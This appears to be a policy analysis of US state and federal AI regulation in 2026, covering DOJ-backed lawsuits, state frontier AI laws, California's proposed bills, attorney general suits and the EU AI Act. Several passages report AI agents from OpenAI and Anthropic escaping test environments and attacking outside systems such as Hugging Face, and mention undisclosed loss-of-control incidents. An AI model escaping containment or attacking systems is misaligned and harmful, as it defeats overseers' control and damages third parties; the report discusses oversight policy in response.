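Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the AI Litigation Task Force in a memo that Justice Department staff received on 9 January 2026. Its members come from several senior offices, and it consults the White House's David Sacks about which laws to challenge, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a separate, newer task force.

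The Justice Department has joined or supported two suits, both of which xAI started.

| Case | Law challenged | Filed | Justice Department's role | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *xAI v. Bonta* | California's training data law, AB 2013 | 29 December 2025 | None found | Judge refused to block the law on 4 March 2026; xAI appealed |
| *xAI v. Weiser* | Colorado's AI discrimination law, SB 24-205 | 9 April 2026 | Joined as a plaintiff on 24 April | Colorado agreed to pause enforcement; no ruling on the law |
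| *xAI v. Ellison* | Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, HF 1606 | 27 July 2026 | Supported xAI in an August filing | Judge refused to block the law on 4 September; xAI appealed the same day |

It is unclear how much of this is the task force's work. When the Justice Department (2026) announced it was joining the Colorado case, it didn't mention the task force. Reporters asked whether the suit was part of the task force's work and got no immediate answer, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Two months later, the Associated Press still reported no indication that the White House had enforced the order by challenging a state's AI law in court.

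Colorado's law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for example when AI helps to choose job candidates. xAI challenged the law with six claims, including ones under the First Amendment and the Commerce Clause. The Justice Department relied on equal protection instead, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate by characteristics such as race and sex, and that it also allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

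That choice limits how much the case can help opponents of frontier laws. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the judge let the government into the case under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives it an automatic right to join equal protection cases of public importance. SB 53 doesn't mention race or sex, so the government would need another legal theory and another way into court, such as suing in its own name.

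xAI and the government still got much of what they wanted in Colorado without a ruling. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April with both sides' agreement, bars the state's attorney general from enforcing the law or any replacement passed in the same session. The bar covers every violation up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI doesn't have to file until 28 days after the state finishes writing its regulations. If Colorado finished on 1 February 2027 and the court denied the motion on 1 June, the state could never enforce the law for anything that happened on or before 15 June.

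On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuit may have hastened the rewrite, but it can hardly be the only cause. Colorado had already delayed the original law, and its attorney general, Phil Weiser, had called it "really problematic" in 2025. These doubts made the state an easy opponent. By contrast, California has defended AB 2013 in court, and the governors of all three states with frontier AI laws signed them knowing that industry or the White House might object.

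Waiting to sue can hurt a company's chances of blocking a state law, as xAI's case in Minnesota shows. The state bans tools that generate realistic images of intimate body parts absent from the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued nearly three months after the governor signed the law and asked for emergency relief three days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank denied a temporary order and then a longer injunction, mainly because xAI had delayed and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He didn't decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. The Justice Department had sided with xAI, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports, even though the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children.

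A developer that wanted to stop the RAISE Act before 1 January 2027 would face the same problem. Hochul signed the final text in March, so a judge could ask why a company that sued in December had waited so long. A developer could still sue after the act takes effect, but would have to comply in the meantime unless it won an injunction. Most large developers have little reason to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic support all three acts, and a company that sued to avoid publishing a safety framework would raise questions about what the framework contained. xAI is the company most likely to sue, since it has already sued three states, but it publishes a framework under SB 53.

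### Which routes threaten frontier laws most

The First Amendment is the most serious threat to the state laws, particularly to the requirement that companies publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A court that objected to that requirement would not necessarily strike down the others. Whistleblower protections mainly restrict how a company treats its staff, and incident reports are largely factual, although a company must sometimes judge whether a model's deception has increased catastrophic risk. The states could also change the requirement so that the summaries give test results and methods without a conclusion about the risk. The summaries would then reveal less about what the company believes, but the requirement would be easier to defend.

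The dormant Commerce Clause is the next strongest basis for a challenge, but a much weaker one. The argument is weak against the three acts and better against laws that would delay releases or contradict another state's rules. An FCC standard could displace more of SB 53 than a court ruling on risk summaries would, but only if judges accepted a view of the commission's powers that recent decisions weigh against. The FTC's proposed statement has little bearing on frontier AI laws.

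Grant conditions can discourage a state from legislating but can't invalidate laws it has passed. The executive order is the weakest way to block state laws. SB 53 has been in force for almost the whole year since Trump signed the order, and the Justice Department has not asked a court to strike the law down.

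## Why might state legislatures do more if Congress does nothing?

If Congress passes nothing, state legislatures will probably do more about frontier AI, mainly through stricter laws in a few large Democratic-led states. Frontier AI laws have spread slowly. At least nine states have considered bills on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but only California, New York and Illinois have enacted a full set of duties. On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced bills that would go much further, letting the state suspend a model's training and limit the computing power a developer uses for AI research.

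### How far have frontier bills spread?

Days after the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer identified three significant frontier AI bills, in California, New York and Michigan. Early in the 2026 sessions, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* also listed bills in Illinois, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Connecticut then adopted one part of the California template.

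| State | Main bill | Control of the legislature in 2026 | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Democratic | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Democratic | Enacted December 2025 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Democratic | Enacted July 2026 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Democratic | Enacted 2026, with only whistleblower protections for frontier developers' staff |
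| Massachusetts | S. 2630, then a stricter text in S. 3228 | Democratic | Senate passed the stricter text; no agreement with the House |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | Divided | Stalled |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Republican majority, officially nonpartisan | No frontier law |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 | Republican | No frontier law |
| Utah | HB 286 | Republican | No frontier law |

The three state frontier AI laws passed their legislatures at a fairly steady pace. New York's RAISE Act passed in June 2025, California's law in September 2025 and Illinois's in the spring of 2026. The pace seems to quicken under federal pressure if the laws are dated by enactment instead, because none was enacted before the moratorium vote, only California's was enacted between that vote and President Trump's executive order of December 2025, and New York's and Illinois's were enacted after the order. But New York's legislature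 had passed its bill before both the vote and the order.

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's bill in late June 2025. It would require a published safety protocol, whistleblower protections and a yearly audit. A year later, CSIS judged that it was "not close to final approval". Michigan's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, so unless the bill passes in the last weeks, a legislator will have to reintroduce it.

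The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills would have required developers to publish a plan for protecting children as well as the usual safety documents. This was a sensible combination for Republican-led states, because Trump's order had listed child safety among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states. But by 1 July all three legislatures had finished their regular sessions without enacting the bills, and Brennen found only Illinois close to enacting a new frontier law.

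Not all Republican legislators oppose these rules. The Illinois bill passed with nearly unanimous support, according to ABC News, and its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threats, saying "we're pretty independent". But no Republican-controlled legislature has passed a frontier law, and it is easier for Republicans to vote for a Democratic bill in Illinois than to pass a frontier bill in Utah.

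Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, spread much faster than laws on frontier models. In 2025 only California and New York enacted a companion chatbot law. By July 2026 Brennen counted 14 more, in eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. California and New York also enacted frontier-model laws in 2025, but only Illinois followed.

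The total number of AI bills is a poor guide to what will pass. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) tracked 635 bills in 2024 and 1,136 in 2025, but the share that became law fell from about 16% to 12%. CCIA reports that nearly every state with an active session in 2026 introduced AI legislation, and it expects more in 2027. That forecast is safe for AI legislation in general, but it is a weak basis for predicting frontier laws.

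### Are states filling a gap that voters want filled?

White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that state legislatures are stepping in to "fill the void" because Congress cannot compromise. Supporters of state action add that voters want states to act. Hayden develops this argument the furthest, treating the state laws themselves as evidence of a national consensus.

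Laws are an indirect measure of public opinion, and most of these concern subjects other than frontier AI. Of the 276 that Hayden analyzed, 82 deal with deepfakes and 43 are budget measures. A voter who wants a ban on fake nude images may have no view on incident reports from AI laboratories.

The 2026 elections give more direct but mixed evidence. Voters backed restrictions on data centers almost everywhere they had the chance. But AI ranked low among voters' concerns in the Blue Rose Research survey, and Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), thinks public trust in AI may be at an all-time low. But legislators can't tell from such distrust whether people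 want a state law, a federal law or a ban on a local data center.

Public worry therefore probably makes it politically safe for legislators to regulate frontier models but puts little pressure on them to do so. A lawmaker in Nashville is unlikely to lose a seat for ignoring catastrophic risk. Chatbots are different because parents can see their children using them, which may explain much of the gap between 14 new laws on chatbots and one on frontier models.

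### If copying is cheap, why have so few states copied?

A legislator who wants a frontier AI law no longer has to write one from scratch. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that legislators "often borrow or mimic ideas and legislation from other states". Massachusetts's S. 2630 reproduced California's text, while Connecticut took only a single provision. Legislators can also draw on experienced advocates. CSIS found that key state lawmakers had coordinated their efforts and that many of the same civil society groups had worked on both the state bills and Europe's code of practice, sometimes with money from the same philanthropies.

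This makes bills easy to draft, but the sponsor still needs committee time, votes and a governor's signature. It also means the spread of frontier AI laws may depend on where a few advocacy groups choose to campaign, and they have good reason to choose California again before Nebraska.

Opponents of regulation have templates too. The Cato Institute points to model legislation on AI from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes bills for states to adopt. A project of the Federalist Society, the conservative lawyers' network, has recommended ALEC's text as the best option for states that want AI innovation. Cato also mentions a working group at the National Conference of State Legislatures that is trying to coordinate state approaches. Because templates are easy to copy, lighter rules could spread in Republican-led states while stricter ones spread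 elsewhere.

Another reason for states to act is that a few large ones can set terms for the whole market, but this weakens the case for other states to copy their laws. People in Nebraska can already read the safety frameworks that California makes developers publish. By copying the law, Nebraska would gain its own incident reports and the right to sue a developer that broke its promises. These benefits are real but modest for a small state with few enforcement lawyers.

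Large states have more reason to go beyond the template, because a stricter rule in one of them can change what developers do everywhere. The record fits this explanation better than it fits widespread copying, since Illinois added audits and the Massachusetts Senate voted to add model evaluations.

Some developers now help states copy each other's laws. OpenAI supports matching state laws, a policy known as reverse federalism. This should make Illinois's SB 315 easier to pass elsewhere, since one of the largest companies it covers would testify for it. But the trade groups opposed SB 315 even after OpenAI endorsed it, and a company that wants matching laws will oppose a state that goes further. OpenAI's support should therefore lead to more laws like the existing ones and make stricter ones harder to pass.

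### What does consumer privacy suggest?

Consumer privacy is the obvious precedent. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law, and 19 states had passed their own by the end of 2024, not counting Florida's narrower one. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, and no other state passed a comparable law until Virginia in 2021. Colorado followed that year, Utah and Connecticut in 2022, then seven states in 2023 and seven more in 2024. State activity slowed in 2025, but DLA Piper's *U.S. Privacy Laws Legislative Update* (2026) describes a new wave.

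Frontier AI laws are spreading faster than state privacy laws did. New York followed California within three months and Illinois within ten, whereas the second privacy law took almost three years. Most of the privacy laws came in the fifth and sixth years after California acted, so a lack of copying in 2026 doesn't rule out copying later.

Later states, however, tended to follow Virginia's law, which businesses found easier to accept than California's. If frontier AI laws spread the same way, many states may eventually have one, but the typical law could be closer to SB 53 than to what Massachusetts or California is considering now.

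The comparison with privacy laws is weak because the two kinds of law differ in how many companies they cover and what a state gains by passing its own. A privacy law covers thousands of businesses, many of them local, and gives the state's residents rights such as having their data deleted. Texans can't demand those rights under California law, so Texas had a reason to pass its own. Frontier laws cover perhaps five to eight companies, most of them based in California, and mainly produce public documents.

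A national settlement is also easier to imagine with so few companies. The White House can bring nearly all the leading developers into one room, as it did for its voluntary accord, but no president could do that with every business that holds customer data. States also may not have six years to act, because AI is developing quickly and a law that copies 2025's definitions in 2031 could be badly out of date.

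### Do state laws push Congress to act?

State laws have given Congress a model. Goodwin (2026) describes the June draft of the Great American AI Act as a plan to nationalize the approach emerging in several states, and its successor, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the same core duties. Phillips-Robins and Singer predicted in 2025 that states could lay the groundwork for broader standards if they converged, or create the feared patchwork of state laws if they didn't, and so far the states have mostly converged.

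It is much less clear whether state laws give Congress a reason to vote. The example of privacy law suggests they may not. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill 53 to 2, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would not guarantee Californians the protections they already had, and the bill never reached the floor. California's law had made the national one harder to pass because its defenders did not want to lose those protections.

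Something similar could happen with frontier AI. Each new state law gives companies another reason to ask for preemption and the law's supporters another reason to refuse. A very strict law might break that pattern by making companies willing to accept strong national duties in exchange for preemption. This is untested because no state has yet enacted a frontier law that developers considered intolerable.

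### What would California's new bills do?

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 comes closest to such a law. According to Newsweek, it would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. The state would assign independent evaluators to large frontier developers. This would avoid a weakness in the Massachusetts proposal, which would let developers choose their own. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release.

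Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, serving customers and risk mitigation, and outsiders would verify the figures. A state office could limit the computing power used for frontier research, delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, and set a minimum share of computing power for risk mitigation.

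Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips to serve customers, 35% for research and 5% for risk mitigation. If the state limited research to 25% and required 10% for mitigation, the developer would have to move 10% of its chips out of research and at least half of those into mitigation. It would also have a strong incentive to relabel research as mitigation. Training a more capable model to study its dangers could plausibly count as either, so the effectiveness of the limits would depend on how the two categories were defined and who checked compliance.

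California's attorney general sponsors both bills with the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Thomas Woodside, who co-founded the Secure AI Project, thinks the bills are likely to be the most significant proposed AI policy anywhere for at least the next few months. He argues for moving quickly because full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, a reason that didn't feature in the fight over SB 53.

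The bills also revive the objection that one state would govern the whole country, since a suspension order from California could keep a model from people everywhere. Newsweek reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wants governments to set legal boundaries for AI development next year, but he didn't say that states should set them.

### What could hold legislatures back?

The most visible threat to states is the loss of federal money, and it seems to have had little effect. Brennen compared states by the size of their broadband grants. By 1 July 2026, states that had enacted an AI law that year averaged $742.2 million and the rest averaged $920.9 million, which would fit with states holding back when they had more at stake. But California, with about $1.9 billion, was in the second group only because its session was still running. It has since enacted AI laws, and moving it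 to the first group changes the averages to about $780 million for states that enacted a law and $874 million for the rest. (Brennen's article swaps these two figures.) A difference that size among 50 states could easily be chance.

Brennen also found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July, down from 39 a year earlier, and suggested that federal pressure might have contributed. Legislative schedules could account for up to four of the ten fewer states, because four legislatures, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. The number of laws fell by a smaller proportion, from 121 to 109.

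Governors have slowed state AI regulation more reliably. Connecticut's SB 5 followed three years of debate and a veto threat against an earlier bill, IAPP reports. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, and the state's 2026 replacement doesn't regulate those systems directly, according to Engine. Even child safety bills can be vetoed. Steptoe (2026) lists a vetoed California bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Sponsors often return with a narrower bill, so a veto can delay regulation without ending it.

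Thin state budgets matter little for laws that mostly require companies to publish documents, and New York makes large developers pay part of the cost. Thin budgets are a serious problem for AB 1 and SB 27, because deciding whether to suspend a training run would take engineers whom OpenAI or Anthropic would hire at several times a state salary. Fees can provide the money, but finding people who are both qualified and independent will be harder.

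According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published in September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs. Senate negotiators have still discussed broader proposals, including a legal duty for AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care") and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would override state AI laws.

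Hashim thinks strong AI legislation became much more likely after the Democratic victory in November. He wrote the morning after the vote that Democrats might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. But even with that many seats, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump keeps his veto, which Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override.

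A national law wouldn't necessarily stop states from regulating AI. AB 1 could survive under Representative Trahan's November proposal, which Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption" because it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override AB 1's evaluator requirement. It is harder to tell whether SB 27's limits on computing, or a ban on risky releases, would survive.

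The prospect of a federal law could make state legislators wait, because Congress might void their work within a year. It could also make them hurry, because a state that acts in the summer of 2027 can still raise the national standard if Congress keeps using state law as its starting point.

### What does each view predict for 2027?

The table lists what each side should expect if its view is right. The thresholds are judgments, chosen so that ordinary results from the 2027 sessions could show either side wrong.

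| Test | If state legislatures are taking on a larger role | If growth is stalling |
|---|---|---|
| New states with a full frontier law | Three or more, including one with a Republican legislature | None or one, with a Democratic legislature |
| California's AB 1 and SB 27 | At least one becomes law with its power to restrict models intact | Lawmakers reduce both to reporting duties, or the governor vetoes them |
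| New frontier bills in Utah, Nebraska or Tennessee | At least one passes a chamber | They die in committee, or only the child safety provisions pass |
| Michigan | Someone reintroduces HB 4668 and it gets a floor vote | The bill lapses and nobody revives it |
| Congress | No preemption, or a floor that leaves stricter state laws in place | A national standard that displaces state frontier duties |

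The record so far suggests a result between the two columns. One or two more Democratic-led states may copy Illinois, and California may well pass something stricter than SB 53 but weaker than what its lawmakers introduced in December. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost their audit requirements before becoming law, and opponents of AB 1 would first try to remove the power to suspend training. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would decide on any bill that passed, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged him to make Becker's bill a priority.

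The largest uncertainty is whether there will be another incident. Lawmakers wrote AB 1 and SB 27 after the Hugging Face break-in, and a worse event could prompt legislatures that have so far ignored frontier models to act. Changes in party control could also matter. Hashim reports that Democrats won the governorships of Georgia and Texas. Every frontier law to date has come from a state with a Democratic governor, though each of those states also had a Democratic legislature.

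Raw bill totals will probably rise in 2027 simply because all 50 legislatures meet, so they will be a bad way to score these forecasts. Utah should give one of the earliest useful results because its session ends in early March, while California's lawmakers have until September.

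## Where could regulation go besides state legislatures?

Attorneys general can sue frontier developers under older laws, injured people can take them to court, governors can set terms for selling to the state, and the European Union regulates many of the same companies. The EU's rules are the strongest of these constraints, and Congress can't preempt them. Much of the American activity concerns chatbots and jobs and would do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, whatever its other benefits.

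### Attorneys general and older laws

State consumer protection laws already ban deceptive business practices, so an attorney general can act against a deceptive AI company without waiting for an AI-specific law. These laws let the state demand documents, seek penalties and ask a judge to order a company to change its practices.

On 12 June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Letitia James of New York sent the company a subpoena. She asked for documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and seniors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). She also asked about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively.

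That investigation could lead to a safer ChatGPT for teenagers, but documents about advertising won't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Much the same is true of the chatbot lawsuits that other states have filed. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, counts at least eight states that allege ChatGPT has, among other harms, hurt children, given dangerous medical advice or coached people to kill themselves or others.

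California's own suit does bear on catastrophic risk. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which both long predate modern AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under constant oversight. He also says the company missed signs for weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

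Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving his subpoena, but the investigation seems to have uncovered a good deal by then. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the summary of the complaint in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 would probably have brought few of these incidents to light, since it didn't require a report of even the Hugging Face attack.

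Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted one violation for each undisclosed incident, of which there were at least 53, the total would be about $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts can count individual misleading messages instead. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, for its marketing of pelvic mesh.

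The court orders Bonta wants could matter more than the money. In 2017 a California appeals court used public nuisance law to make three companies pay for cleaning up lead paint in older homes, decades after they had promoted it. A judge who accepted Bonta's argument could order OpenAI to isolate its test environments properly and monitor them. But Bonta would have to show a continuing danger, and OpenAI says it has tightened isolation and added monitoring since July.

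OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out his company over a problem every major lab has found. He has a point, since agents from Anthropic also broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). That doesn't excuse OpenAI if it misled people, but it shows the limits of suing one company. An order against OpenAI wouldn't bind other developers, and the case could take years.

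### What injury suits can and can't do

People harmed by a product can sue its maker for negligence or defective design, and judges have begun to apply those rules to chatbots. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product.

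The two sides settled the case in January 2026, before a verdict. By then Character.AI had stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuit was not the only reason, since regulators were also pressing the company, but companies often change a product long before a case reaches a jury.

When an injured person wins a lawsuit against an AI company, the court usually awards money and can sometimes order the company to stop a practice. During the case, it can also force the company to hand over internal documents. Courts don't normally write testing programs for the industry, but other developers may still pay attention because an appeals court's decision can set the standard for later cases in the same state.

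The chatbot suits could reduce the risk of a biological attack only indirectly. A ruling that a model is a product, and that its maker must design it with reasonable care, would also help the families of people killed in such an attack to sue the maker.

Liability works least well for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets could spend $500 million to remove a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The precaution is worth the money to society, since it prevents $1 billion of expected harm. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so the precaution saves it only $200 million in expected liability. A developer that cared only about money would skip it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the harm and what the developer can pay, if any insurer would sell that much cover.

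The victims would also have to prove what caused the harm, which could be difficult if an attacker had used several models and a library. Any lawsuit would come only after the disaster. Still, OpenAI's short-lived support for the Illinois liability bill suggests that developers have taken the risk of lawsuits seriously enough to seek protection from it.

### Governors' orders and state purchasing

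A governor can direct state agencies and decide how the state spends its money, but can't create new duties for private companies without the legislature. For example, Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 gave two agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, including outside evaluation of models and a kill switch. Both ideas were in SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, partly because he thought it could curtail innovation. The order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

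The agencies consulted four outside experts, and Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describe the main ones:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies.
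- Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.
- The state could cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

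The first would be the biggest change, because developers currently write their own standards. The reporting change would give California the shortest deadline of the three states. The developer that found falsified logs at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March would have to tell California by 9 a.m. on Wednesday, a day before it had to tell New York and Illinois.

As recently as June, CSIS wrote that the kill switch had lost traction. Kay (2026) reports in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* that it may not be technically feasible either. A developer can presumably cut off a model that runs only in its own data centers, but it can't recall weights that somebody has stolen or downloaded. The recommendations account for some of this difficulty by describing several layers of intervention instead of a single switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California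 to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

A shutdown switch is useful only if someone notices the problem. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and if Bonta is right, OpenAI didn't know about it until afterwards. An official with the power to order a shutdown would have had no reason to use it. Monitoring and quick reporting would have helped more in that case.

None of the recommendations is law. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". AB 1 and SB 27, which California lawmakers introduced on 7 December, would enact versions of several of these ideas, so regulation through the governor would still depend on the legislature.

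California's voters could bypass the legislature with a ballot measure. In January the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed measure that would create an independent commission with authority over frontier AI companies. The commission would still act under state law, so Congress could preempt its rules.

A governor has more freedom to set rules for what the state buys. In March 2026 Newsom ordered agencies to recommend new certifications for companies that sell to the state. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) calls public purchasing "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". The certifications would cover harmful bias, civil rights violations, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. They would do little about catastrophic risk because they would not cover weapons, cyberattacks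 or loss of control.

States could go further as buyers by refusing to purchase any model that an independent evaluator had not tested. This would achieve some of what Massachusetts wants without regulating developers. A developer that disliked the terms could give up the sale, and for the largest companies one state's business is probably a small share of revenue. The condition would have more force if several big states adopted it together.

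The March order also directs California's chief information security officer to review federal decisions to label a company a supply chain risk. If the label was improper, the officer can help agencies keep buying from the company.

### California's registry of private auditors

Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that should make it easier to find qualified outsiders to assess AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence and integrity.

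Neither California law requires developers to hire an auditor. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements", which could wrongly suggest otherwise. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but doesn't license auditors. A developer could hire a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit, but the Illinois requirement starts in January 2028 and California's registry isn't due until 2029. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on both California laws.

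OpenAI endorsed both bills, and it and Anthropic have said they will commit to third-party checks. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to fear from it than a company with no safety staff would, because they already work with outside testers. A state-approved report could also help them win customers or defend themselves in court. The checks are voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can decline them.

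Keeping auditors independent is the harder problem. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. To address this, the November recommendations call for licensing auditors, revoking the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise, and having state officials consider assigning evaluations themselves. They also call for a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster, which seems counterproductive if the state wants more audits.

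Until a law requires companies to use registered auditors, these auditors will reduce catastrophic risk only at companies that use them voluntarily. To cover the other companies, California would have to add a requirement like Illinois's or the one AB 1 proposes.

### Laws on chatbots, jobs, data centers and DNA

States regulate the use of AI much more readily than its development. On 10 September, California Governor Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists several bills on work that he signed on 30 September. Employers in California may not rely only on AI to discipline or fire someone, and must disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. California also passed laws that month to protect people who live near data centers.

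These laws may be good for the people they cover. They would not make a catastrophe noticeably less likely:

- **Child safety:** A chatbot that refuses to flirt with a 13-year-old can run on a model that would help an adult plan a cyberattack. Some filtering techniques carry over, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal experiment, where no consumer chatbot rule would have reached them.
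- **Employment:** A human check on firing decisions protects workers from bad software. It doesn't change what a frontier model can do or how its developer tests it.
- **Data centers:** Rules on noise, water or electricity prices affect where companies build. A state could slow training if it blocked enough construction, but a developer can train in another state and offer the model everywhere.

Industry has accepted some of these laws more easily than the frontier bills, and OpenAI endorsed two of them before Newsom acted. One, the gene synthesis law AB 1864, bears directly on catastrophic risk, unlike the other laws on uses and inputs.

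AB 1864 requires companies that make DNA to order to verify their customers and check what genetic material they ship. An amateur might learn from a model how to assemble a dangerous virus, but would still need the genetic material. Screening can stop the order whichever model the amateur used, including a stolen one or one from a Chinese developer that ignores SB 53. It doesn't help against somebody who buys from a supplier abroad that doesn't screen orders, so a national or international rule would be better. Screening also does nothing about cyberattacks or loss of control.

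An input law like this also has a political advantage. It doesn't regulate AI models, so there is no obvious reason a preemption clause aimed at model developers would cover it.

### Europe's rules for the same companies

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they trained them. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the category with the heaviest duties, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimates put about eighteen models above that threshold, compared with three above the American states' threshold, which is ten times higher. CSIS notes that the European Commission can also add smaller models to the category if it considers them dangerous, which addresses a gap that California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53.

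Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

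The Commission has used these powers mainly by getting companies to sign a code of practice, which explains how to comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code went far beyond the act. Meta must still follow the law and show that it complies in some other way.

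The code covers more incidents than SB 53. Signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified, although the agents ran on experimental models and the EU's rules apply to models that a company puts on the European market. CSIS notes that the act itself doesn't require third-party evaluations and that they are controversial in Europe too. The code does ask signatories to use independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

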